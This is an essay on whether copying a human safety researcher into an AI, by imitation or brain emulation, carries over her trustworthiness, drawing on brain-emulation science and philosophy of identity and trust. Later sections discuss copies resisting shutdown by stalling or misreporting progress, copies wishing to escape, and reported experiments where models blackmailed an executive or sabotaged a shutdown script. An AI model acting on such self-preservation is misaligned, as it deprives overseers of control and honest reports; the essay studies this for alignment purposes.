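A person's record can include her reasons, which a list of rules lacks. She may have argued for years about why a failed run belongs in the paper, and a model that had learned the argument might apply it in cases the rule doesn't mention. *Teaching Claude why*, published in 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that explaining the reasons behind rules can improve how well a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It also reports that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. A related study by Li and colleagues found that models were less likely to reinterpret their rules when the training explained the values behind them.

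In a harder test, Khursheed and colleagues wrote the same five rules into three constitutions. One gave no reasons, one stated that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the rules from a single value, the interests of the United States. In the third, for example, harm is wrong because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. After the opposing training, all three groups of models were about equally harmful and made excuses for getting around the rule against harm about equally often.

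The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmlessness, which agrees with the constitution, while Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for violating it. The reason given was also strange, and each constitution went through character training only once, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. A real researcher's reasons would be richer and better connected to the work. But nobody has shown that better reasons still guide a model that is rewarded for ignoring them, so for now a developer would be wiser to remove the reward than to rely on the reasons.

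## Is a brain emulation a better ground for trust than an imitation of outputs?

The copies described so far learn from what somebody has said, written or done. A brain emulation would instead reproduce the workings of the researcher's brain, and nobody would train it to be honest. If it worked, it would be honest for the same reasons as the researcher, because the same processes would be running.

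*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches the original's outputs by any means. An emulation matches them by reproducing the original's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. Asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

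Emulating the researcher's brain would solve much of the problem of borrowed confidence, because the emulation would remember the logs she had read and the remark at lunch that made her distrust a dataset.

### What copying the causes adds

Write sₜ for the state of the researcher's brain at step t. Her action depends on that state, and the state then changes with what she does and perceives:

aₜ drawn from G(sₜ), then sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

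Her policy, p(a | h), is the result of running the rules F and G from her starting state s₀ through the history h. An imitator learns p directly from the histories in her record and has to guess it for all the others. An emulation instead needs s₀, F and G. If it has all three right, it has her policy for every history, including those nobody has observed. The chain-rule argument assumed a match on every history, which no record of her behaviour could establish.

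Scientists also have to learn F and G from observations, so an emulation generalises too. But it generalises about how cells behave, and a situation that is new to the researcher need not push her neurons outside their normal range. She may never have decided whether one AI system should take over the development of others, but her neurons would presumably use the same chemistry for that decision as for any other. A laboratory can measure how a type of cell responds across its normal range without anyone facing the decision. Those measurements seem a safer basis for predicting what she would do than her past conduct, as long as small errors in billions of cells don't add up to a large one.

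Fruit flies provide some evidence that brain emulation works. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain with about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Every neuron had the same properties, and the number of synapses between two neurons determined how strongly one affected the other. The team fitted a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the sugar sensors made one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. They then compared the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions were right.

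The grooming circuit had played no part in the fitting, so this is the kind of generalisation a developer would want. Still, about 15 predictions were wrong, and both circuits were already well understood. (Shiu is also one of the writers of the 2025 report.)

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. A rough estimate supports this. Ten million words, more than most researchers ever write, hold perhaps 100 million bits at ten bits a word. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse would be a million times as much information. But a developer doesn't need to recover every synapse, because many slightly different brains would make the same decisions about experiments, and a base model has already learned a great deal about how people think. The researcher's record might therefore be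 enough to determine how honest she is, even though it can't determine her whole brain.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), showed that a system's behaviour doesn't determine its inner workings. He imagined programmers listing every conversation a person could type in an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. They might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds an entry that begins the same way as the conversation so far and types the next line. It would answer anything sensibly, but because the programmers had done all the thinking, Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

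Nobody could build Block's lookup table. Block considers the objection that there are about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ meaningful conversations of 100 sentences of 20 words each, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. An imitator based on a language model is far too small to store an answer for every conversation, so it has to compute its answers, though perhaps not as the researcher would.

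In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the philosophical conclusion. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

If a lookup table held exactly what the researcher would say in every conversation, its work would be as good as hers, and a developer who only wanted reliable work would have no reason to care that nobody was thinking. But the developer could never check all the entries, and because the entries are independent, someone could change the one the machine reaches when asked to approve a dangerous system without affecting any other conversation.

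Unlike a table, a person uses the same brain processes for many decisions. A change large enough to make the researcher approve a dangerous system would probably affect her judgment elsewhere too, and her colleagues might notice. So knowing how a system works helps a developer judge whether its good behaviour in tests will extend to untested cases. An emulation would have this advantage over a table, and perhaps over an imitator whose workings nobody understands.

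Block doubted that even a computer tracking the state of all your neurons would think. He argued that it would behave just as you do when you do philosophy, but would only be calculating what you would do. He admitted that the argument was just a sketch, and he allowed in a footnote that some symbol-manipulating machines are intelligent. If he is right about the neuron simulator, an emulation could do reliable research without being anyone. That would matter to people who think trust requires somebody to trust, but it wouldn't make the research worse.

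### What an emulation requires

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the programme that most later work refers to. They assume that a simulation at some intermediate level of detail, above single molecules, would reproduce everything that matters about the brain. Nobody yet knows which level would be sufficient. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some experts think simulating neurons and their connections would be enough, while others suspect that the shapes of individual molecules matter.

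The work would go roughly like this:

1. While the person is alive, scientists record the activity of as many neurons as they can.
2. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
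4. Scientists add what the images mostly leave out, such as which chemicals each neuron releases and how strongly each synapse acts.
5. They run a model built from all this, connect it to a real or simulated body, and compare its activity and behaviour with the recordings.

The second step destroys the brain, so the researcher would be dead before her emulation first ran. A developer could compare an imitator with the living researcher every week and have the imitator ask her when in doubt, but could do neither with the emulation.

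The table shows how far the mapping has got. The first column covers the fly, whose brain and nerve cord have a complete wiring diagram.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Synapses | over 50 million | perhaps 200 billion | 100 trillion or more |
| Largest piece mapped in detail | the whole brain | 1 mm³, about 0.2% | 1 mm³, about a millionth |
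| Images at 10 nm resolution | about 80 terabytes | about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (over 2 billion terabytes) |

The mouse synapse figure assumes that the whole brain is as densely connected as the mapped piece, which has about 523 million synapses. The human figure is a common rough estimate. People had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron in recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100. At that price, reconstructing a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

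Recording activity may be even harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest anyone has come is about 80%, in larval zebrafish, and those recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes. In people, scientists can record single cells only in clinical settings and in tiny volumes of the brain.

The most complete work on mice covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was awake, then mapped the same tissue, so scientists can compare wiring with activity in a single animal. Existing models of mouse cortex still use algorithms to infer how cells connect. A single modern chip is about fast enough to run a simplified model of the whole mouse brain, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds.

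### Flies that walk

In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body, which could then feed, groom and move. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had published the code for the brain model, which was not new, but not the part that links it to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. As of 2025 the mapping projects were aiming for 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole, so unless mapping speeds up enormously, Eon would have to guess most of the wiring.

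About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a "digital sphinx" as a warning. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team attached the simulated wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a virtual fly. The real worm has 302 neurons and no legs. After training to imitate the leg movements of real flies, the sphinx walked realistically.

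The sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is faithful if somebody has trained the system to walk. Likewise, if scientists guessed the strengths of a researcher's synapses and then adjusted them until the model talked like her, they would have built an imitation of her outputs, even though the model was structured like a brain. Shiu's model is more convincing than the sphinx because its makers had only one number to adjust.

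In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (September 2026) examined a wave of videos of virtual flies playing video games and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace didn't run a full loop from senses to movement through the fly's wiring. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and couldn't play others.

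Mineault also explains that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells. This may be tolerable in flies, because their brains are very alike and the wiring drives much of what they do. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Someone copying a researcher wants what she has learned over decades, and much of that may be stored in the synaptic strengths that the diagram leaves out.

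### An emulation that is nearly right

Small errors in emulating the researcher's brain may produce a person with brain damage, rather than the odd text that would come from a slightly inaccurate imitation of her outputs. People with injuries to the front of the brain can keep their knowledge and vocabulary but make reckless decisions, sometimes without noticing any change in themselves. An emulation with faulty dopamine signalling might likewise sound like the researcher and remember her work but lack the judgment that made her worth copying. Employers' experience of how consistent people are comes mostly from healthy people, so it would be a poor guide to how such an emulation would behave.

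Fixing the fault could also raise a moral problem. If the emulation can suffer, every failed version may be somebody in distress, and a developer may have no right to keep adjusting and restarting it. Anders Sandberg raised the ethics of such work in a paper that its publisher announced under the title *Can software suffer?* (2014).

Even a perfect copy of the researcher's brain would lack the rest of her body. Zanichelli and colleagues collect findings that show how much this matters in flies. Isolation can make flies more aggressive and disturb their sleep, and hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed ones. A mouse brain contains between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of them classical signalling peptides, and sensors can track only a few. Shiu's model has no hormones and treats dopamine as purely excitatory.

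The people running an emulated researcher would have to decide what her simulated body reports to her brain, and whether she ever feels hungry, tired or lonely. They might be tempted to leave out tiredness so that she works longer. But her caution late in a long day may depend on feeling tired, and her years of good conduct all took place in a body that got tired. (She might also have her own opinions about being software.)

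An emulation can also be faithful every time it runs and still mislead, because someone else decides how often to run it. Suppose the researcher would approve a certain dangerous system on 2% of occasions, depending on her mood and what she happened to think of first. A manager who wants approval restores the same saved state 100 times, with small random differences. The chance that at least one run approves is

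1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The manager can then show colleagues a genuine recording of her saying yes. The same trick works with an imitator, but a recording of an emulation would be more persuasive because she might really have said it.

Someone could also edit the emulated researcher. A wiring diagram with known cell properties would offer many places to intervene, for example to make her less anxious or more willing to please. The original researcher's record would then be evidence about a different person from the one being run. So a developer would need to trust both the emulation and whoever controls the computer. Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes emulation as something that may help to build safe AI but not as a stable end state.

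Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also think a lot depends on computer security. They expect open development to make the technology safer if the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, and they tentatively favour it. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may make things worse. Developers can publish their software without publishing a scan of a researcher's brain, but anyone who stole the scan could run and edit an emulation of her in private.

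Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard test of whether an emulation is accurate. They list minimum features for an emulation, such as an accurate connectome, but add that having these features doesn't make it faithful. They want tests of behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of brain activity. Shiu's team could silence particular neurons in living flies and check whether the model had predicted the effect. Nobody can do this throughout a researcher's brain, and certainly not after her death, so most of the evidence would have to come from whether the emulation talks and decides as she did.

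The developer would then be back to comparing outputs, but experiments on cells and small animals could show independently that the method works. If it had correctly predicted new behaviour in hundreds of mice, without retuning for each one, a good match with a human's record would be much stronger evidence than the same match from an imitator. That would make emulation the better ground for trust. However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and no one has yet mapped a mammal's whole brain at the level of synapses.

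### Between imitation and emulation

Some models take part of their design from the brain and learn the rest. One models the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The team wanted to find the motion detector "that does it the way the fly does" (Michigan Public, 2024). They fixed the wiring between 64 types of neuron and trained the model to detect movement in video clips, without showing it any recordings of a fly's neurons. Its predictions agreed almost entirely with 26 studies of living flies, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. The right wiring mattered, because the model did much worse when the team disrupted it. A wiring diagram and a task were enough to recover a good deal of the fly's inner workings in this case. But the fly's eye repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, and detecting motion is much easier to define as a task than having good judgment.

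Another fly model learned mainly from behaviour. Cowley and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, filmed 459 pairs of flies during courtship and genetically silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in each group of males. When training the model on males with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit. The training included no recordings of neural activity, but the activity of the model's units later correlated with that of real neurons at 0.35. Behaviour under interference thus gives some information about internal workings that ordinary behaviour doesn't. The closest a developer could come with a researcher is to change what she knows, by withholding a document or giving her a false lead, and see how her conclusions change.

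Models can also be trained directly on brain recordings. One such model learned from about two hours of activity in some 70,000 neurons of a single zebrafish larva and predicted what the brain would do next. Its predictions were better for the next moment than for later ones, including in a task it hadn't trained on. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, which suggests that recordings of one brain may not help much in predicting another, though Zanichelli and colleagues warn against reading much into a single attempt. Recording a researcher's brain from outside her skull would give a far coarser picture. Such recordings might show when she hesitates before signing something, and a copy that hesitated at the same points would be a little more believable, but the recordings wouldn't show why she hesitated.

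Recorded reasoning is much easier to collect. A developer could ask the researcher to think aloud while she works, and train the copy on her thoughts as well as her decisions. The imitator that trusted any result with a neat chart would have been much more likely to learn the right reason if it had also trained on her saying "I've run this three times, so I believe it". The developer could also check each step of the copy's reasoning against hers, not just its conclusion.

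But spoken reasoning is still an output. People leave out steps without noticing, and a researcher who knows that others will read her thoughts may tidy them up. A copy could also learn to produce her kind of reasoning after reaching its answer some other way. The developer can test for this by changing a step, for example by telling the copy that two of the three repeats failed. If the copy stays just as confident, its conclusion doesn't depend on the reason it gave.

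## Would a copy that knows it is a copy keep the original's loyalties?

Suppose a developer has obtained a faithful copy of the researcher, and the copy learns what it is. Its character and reasoning stay the same, but much of what it believed about itself is false. It has never signed a contract, the children it remembers have never met it, and somebody else can switch it off. Whether it stays loyal depends on which of the researcher's values refer to the researcher.

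Some of the researcher's values are impartial. If she thinks a paper should include the failed runs, it makes no difference who wrote the paper or who holds the opinion. Others are self-directed, such as her concern for her own children, career, and survival. A copy can express these in exactly her words and mean something different, because "my" can refer to the copy.

### Values with a "my" in them

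In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and more facts about the world wouldn't help, because they already have all of them. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Ordinary beliefs are a special case of this. For example, someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

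Lewis treated desires the same way. A saintly crusader wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, and a snob wants to live in a better part of town. Either everyone in a world has what the crusader wants or nobody does, but the snob can have what he wants while his neighbour goes without.

The crusader's values give a number v(w) to each possible world w. The snob's values give a number v(w, i), where i is the inhabitant whose position matters. The copy and the original live in the same world, so v(w) is the same for both, and copying values of this form is enough to pass them on. With v(w, i), the copy has to choose who i is, and it could choose the original or itself.

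Lewis discusses a puzzle of this kind from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat with a dog behind it wants to get onto a roof. Whether it wants to live in a world with two such cats, one on the roof and one in the dog's jaws, depends on which cat it is. The same question arises about a world in which the researcher wins a prize on the day the laboratory deletes her copy.

Another of Lewis's examples suggests what copying does by default. Heimson is a madman who believes he is David Hume, and we can suppose that everything in his head relevant to his beliefs matches Hume's. Lewis says that the two men believe the same thing, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Similarly, a copy that hasn't yet learned it is a copy shares the researcher's belief "I am the researcher", but is wrong. If it wants to survive, it has the same desire as the researcher, but it wants the copy to survive.

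The copy's loyalties might change once it learns that it is a copy. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* asks how people come to care about themselves in particular, given that nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain. A commenter suggested that the brain needs only a pointer, like a number that gives the position of some data in a file. The same number refers to different data when moved to another computer.

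An adult can identify herself by a pointer ("me") and by a description (her name, face and history). For the original, the two have always picked out the same person, so we can't tell from her record which one her self-directed values follow. A copy that knows it is a copy has to choose, because the two now pick out different people. If it follows the description, it will care about the original as a devoted friend would. If it follows the pointer, it will have its own interests, some of which will conflict with hers.

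### One copy with six months to run

Suppose the copy learns on its first day, once the original has gone home, that it is a copy and that the laboratory will switch it off after six months of work on a safety problem.

The copy's wish to get the science right is impartial and should survive learning that it is a copy. It can no longer win a promotion, so it has one less reason to hide a failed run. But it also loses the fear of disgrace, which the Dutch survey of misconduct suggested may keep some researchers honest.

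The original promised her employer that she would follow its safety rules and see the project through. A copy that follows the description would regard this as her promise and might keep it to protect her good name. A copy that follows the pointer remembers giving its word and may feel bound by it, though whether it is bound depends on what we think trust consists of. It may also notice that her salary still goes to her. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that we hold people responsible for what they did at earlier stages of their lives, and suggests that closely related AI instances may similarly share rights and responsibilities. A copy that shares the researcher's duty to work may therefore also share her right to resign.

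The researcher's confidentiality agreements should carry over to the copy fairly well, because a secret usually protects somebody else, and revealing it does the same harm whoever reveals it. But the copy may decide that it isn't bound because it never signed anything. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent for a copy that will be gone in six months. Bostrom and Shulman think the economics of software might require limits on an AI instance's ability to sell valuable intellectual property that it embodies. If the researcher once worked for a competitor, her present employer could also press the copy for the competitor's secrets in ways it could never press her, because it controls the computer the copy runs on.

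The researcher's love for her family includes two desires. She wants her children to be healthy and happy, and the copy can want this for the same children without any conflict with her. She also wants to be the one who brings them up, and she and the copy can't both have that role. A copy that wants that role for itself will miss the children, and may ask to call them or to have its share of the pay go to them. Anyone who controls its contact with them would have leverage over it.

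The wish to go on existing makes the greatest difference. If the copy wants the original to go on existing, it has little to worry about, because she is in good health. If it wants to go on existing itself, it is in the position of someone with a terminal diagnosis. Many people who learned that they had six months to live would quit their jobs and go home, so a copy that reacted exactly as she would might refuse to work at all. The employer has only seen how she behaves when she expects to live for decades.

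The copy might also do the work but slant its conclusions. Suppose the laboratory will switch it off once it reports that the safety problem is solved. It could then keep itself running by saying it needs more time. The original may have often resisted the temptation to advance her career by calling a problem solved too early, but she has never had to call one solved when doing so would end her life.

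### If she carries on, what does the copy lose?

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a scanner that creates an exact replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth, where he learns that he is about to die. His replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit argued that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. In his view, what matters is that the survivor has the right psychological links with him, such as shared memories, intentions and character, even if the survivor is not the same person.

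The copy is in the position of the Parfit who stays on Earth, except that here the original lives on. If Parfit is right and the copy accepts his argument, it has much less reason to resist the switch. Read (2015), in *The Tale Parfit Tells*, challenges both Parfit's method and the moral he draws, using *The Prestige*, a novel and film in which a magician makes duplicates of himself. A copy that agreed with Read might take no comfort in the original's survival.

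Professional philosophers disagree about a simpler case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey in which more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question covers only a person's later "descendants", not "copy-siblings", which are two copies with a common ancestor. After the first day, the original and the copy are more like siblings, since neither will remember what the other goes through.

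How much the copy loses therefore depends on how long it has run. Shulman mentions the view that replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Losing six months is harder to dismiss, because by then the copy may have made friends in the laboratory and changed some of its views, and all of that would be lost.

The copy's beliefs about survival affect its work whether or not they are true, so the developer doesn't need to find out who is right. The copy will start with the original's opinion, so the developer can ask her before making it. But an opinion she gives casually might not last through the copy's final week.

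### Could she agree to it in advance?

The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, suggests that emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. The researcher would agree to the six months and the switch, and her copy would wake up remembering that it had agreed.

This would probably help, since a person who keeps her word in other matters has a reason to keep it here. But an exchange under Wei Dai's post shows why a purely selfish person's agreement would not bind her copy. Suppose she is about to become two copies, and one of them will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, she cares about both future copies, so she wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. Afterward, the chooser has the same selfish character, but "me" now refers only to itself, so it takes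 the one unit.

The same applies to the shutdown. Before the copying, the researcher may think six months of work justifies it, partly because she expects to go on living in her own body, but afterwards the copy bears the whole loss.

Shulman sees the same gap and expects people to try to close it. If an emulation creates two others and cares equally about both, its wishes are best served when those two care equally about each other. Even someone who cares only about her own future selves would therefore want to use psychological methods to make her copies less selfish toward one another. If the methods work, the copies will cooperate better, but their loyalties will differ from those of the woman the employer vetted.

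### Loyal to whom?

The copy could also be loyal to other copies. Shulman describes *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most productive moment, run a copy from that state for an hour's task, delete the copy and start again. He thinks this might increase output on short tasks severalfold. Selfish emulations would rather escape than take part.

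He also thinks such a group could be unusually trustworthy. Its copies start with the motives of one saved emulation, so testers could study those motives through staged situations, psychological tests and direct observation of the software. A copy could also consent to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change its values much. On this view, the switch at six months protects the developer, and six months may be too long.

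It is uncertain whether people would accept this. Shulman compares it to a soldier who is willing to die for her country and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. Unlike the soldier, though, the copies are loyal to their shared aims, which may not be the developer's. Shulman also warns that copies of one saved state could staff a uniform army, police force and bureaucracy, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. A group that treats the loss of most of its members as routine would also be harder to deter from starting a war.

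Bostrom and Shulman state the hopeful half of this more carefully, saying that AIs with "non-indexical goals" can be copied to give a population of identically motivated agents. Non-indexical goals are what we have called impartial values, so the claim doesn't cover most people, who have plenty of self-directed ones. They also warn that consent is not always enough to protect a copy's interests, because somebody could engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous underclass. A developer looking for a researcher whose copies accept their shutdown calmly may be looking for that unusually compliant person.

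*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes what an economy of emulations, or ems, might be like. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies. Many would be "spurs", which begin at the start of a working day and end by its close, often after a task of about an hour. He predicts that ems would think of a spur's end as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as death, an attitude that would benefit a developer.

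The copies of one person would form a clan, and Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. Copies in a laboratory would therefore probably work smoothly with each other and with the original. He also expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than nepotism is now, bad enough to undermine the reliability of professional experts. A copied researcher judging a report by another copy of herself may go easy on it, and a laboratory would need firm rules against such favouritism.

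A critic at Econlib doubts that robot-like ems would form clans at all, because they would belong to their human owners' teams instead. That would suit a developer who owns the copy. But the argument doesn't fit a faithful copy very well, because the researcher isn't robot-like and has never had an owner.

In his reply to Shulman, Hanson doubts that copies need such strong loyalty. Evolution and human organisations have produced closely shared values in small groups, but much less so in large ones, and detecting and removing differences may take a lot of resources. Copies that adapt to different tasks may also be hard to merge again. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the same cooperation, as they do for people who don't love each other. His approach depends less on a copy's character than Shulman's does. But contracts work best on someone with something to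 lose, which is less true of our copy every week.

All these predictions are about a technology that doesn't exist. Hanson's contented ems also come from fierce competition, in which employers copy the people who take well to copying and drop the rest. The first safety researcher to be copied would not have been selected that way. Her colleagues would have chosen her for her honesty and judgment, which are weak evidence of how she feels about spurs.

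Two suggestions from Bostrom and Shulman would help even with a copy that wants to live. The first is to store the states of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, which lets a developer act on safety needs now and still meet its obligations to them afterward. The laboratory could tell the copy that it will be paused and kept, with some chance of running again. This weakens the motive to escape or stall, as long as the copy believes the promise. The second is to let an earlier saved state approve or veto later changes to a mind. At the end of the third month, the laboratory could wake the copy saved on the first morning and ask it to review what its later self has been doing. The earlier copy has the original's loyalties and hasn't spent three months thinking about being switched off, though it will soon realize that it faces the same prospect.

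### Should the developer tell an imitator what it is?

An emulation or a person who learns of being a copy can reason about what that means. A trained imitator has a different problem, because the researcher's record contains no moment when she learns that she is a model. In the record, "I" always refers to a woman with a body, an office and a past, and log loss rewards the imitator for writing as she would. Nothing in the training shows what should follow if that description is false of the writer.

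Lewis, borrowing an example from John Perry, describes an amnesiac named Lingens who is lost in a university library. Lingens can read his own biography and a full description of the library and still not know that he is the man in the book or which aisle he is standing in. Similarly, an imitator may have learned a great deal about language models, even that laboratories train them to imitate researchers, and continue to write as the researcher until something in its own situation shows that it is one of those models.

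Whether an agent is the original or the copy matters because the right action can depend on it. Lewis supposes that Lingens, a lost amnesiac, knows he is in one of two libraries. The way out is downstairs in one and upstairs in the other. Both libraries exist, and each has a lost amnesiac inside, so Lingens can know everything about the world and still go the wrong way. Similarly, the researcher and her imitator both exist. If a note reads "trust your memory of last month's run", the researcher should do so, but the imitator has no such memory and should look up the log.

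If the developer tells the imitator that it is a copy, its situation will be unlike anything in the researcher's record. The developer can no longer check its next action against hers, because she has never been told that she is a copy. The imitator must draw on something else, perhaps science fiction about rebellious copies or the many texts in which AI assistants describe themselves. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about the nature of AI and whether it is self-aware were among those that pulled models away from their usual character, so losing the record's guidance may be especially harmful here.

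If the developer says nothing, the imitator stays close to the record but its work rests on a falsehood. It will promise to check something on Monday and rely on conversations it never had. It may also find out, from the speed of its own replies or from a new paper under its name that it didn't write. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand in each working hour that it meets something conclusive. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,040 hours, and the chance that it finds out is

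1 − 0.999^1,040 ≈ 65%

The copy would then learn the truth at an unpredictable moment, possibly halfway through an important experiment, and would also learn that the developer had deceived it. An honest researcher who discovered her employer had lied about something so basic would start to wonder what else was untrue, and a good imitation of her would act as if it wondered too.

Experiments on AI assistants suggest that news of a shutdown can make them behave badly. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 leading models, from several developers, control of email accounts at fictional companies. Some models had access to emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many of these models threatened to expose him in at least some runs. That year Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged a script about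 to shut it down. It did so much less often when instructed to allow the shutdown.

These experiments put AI assistants in contrived situations, so the results are weak evidence about a pure imitator. They do show that a model's good behavior in ordinary work doesn't predict how it will react to news of its shutdown. A copied safety researcher would also know about such experiments, and might suspect that the announcement of its own shutdown was another one. Hanson expects ems who suspect they are in a simulation to be especially loyal, but this would help the developer only while the suspicion lasted.

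Telling the imitator that it is a copy seems better than not telling it, mainly because the developer can then study its reaction. Before any real work depends on the answer, the developer can give the news in different words to many fresh runs and see which of the researcher's commitments the imitator keeps. The developer doesn't get this chance if the imitator finds out by accident.

The researcher can help by adding to her record. She may already be spending some weeks working with only the copy's information, so that it doesn't learn to imitate confidence based on things it doesn't know. During that time, she could read the message that will tell the imitator it is a copy, and answer as she thinks she would if it were true. She could also write down what she wants a copy to do about her children, her former employer's secrets and a request to go on running. Training on this material would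 give the imitator something better than science fiction to draw on, though she would still have been pretending, because she would know that the message was not about her.

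## Can trust that rests on relationships, stakes and accountability pass to a copy?

A laboratory has reason to expect honest reports from a researcher it employs because she is honest, has promised to follow its rules, hopes to work there next year, and would have to explain herself if she faked a result. Copying can reproduce her honesty, but the other reasons depend on her situation, which even an exact copy may not share.

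The chain-rule argument leaves these facts out because it treats trust as prediction, as some theorists do. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, for example, defined trust as the probability we assign to someone doing something that affects us. By that definition, an exact copy in the same position deserves the same trust as the original.

Most philosophers who write about trust think it involves more than reliance, because we react differently when it fails. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), mentions Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Someone whose friend breaks a promise has more reason to complain. Philosophers disagree about what explains this difference, so their theories differ on what a copy would have to inherit.

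### Five theories of trust

Baier thinks trusting people means relying on their good will towards us. A shopper may rely on a shopkeeper's love of profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but she trusts him only if she also expects him to want his customers unharmed. On this account, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm us through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

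The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Trust* sets out the usual objection, that relying on someone's good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. We trust strangers without assuming they feel anything for us, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her.

An exact copy of the researcher remembers the same colleagues and wishes them well, so on Baier's account her trustworthiness passes to it. But Baier also suggests that for trust to be proper, the trusted person should have had some chance to accept or refuse it, and the copy may not meet this condition. The researcher had that chance when she took the job, whereas the copy was already in the job when it woke up. The problem is bigger for an imitator that has only learned to write what she would write, because it may wish nobody well. In that case its manager can only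 rely on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, and cannot trust it in Baier's sense.

Russell Hardin based his account of trust on self-interest. In a 2002 explanation quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. He called this encapsulated interest, since your interests come to include mine.

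The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He wants to keep them and serves most of their interests, but they wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew why. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, by the philosopher Karen Jones, uses one of Hardin's examples against him. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, a merchant named Trifonov and an army officer profit privately from army money. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

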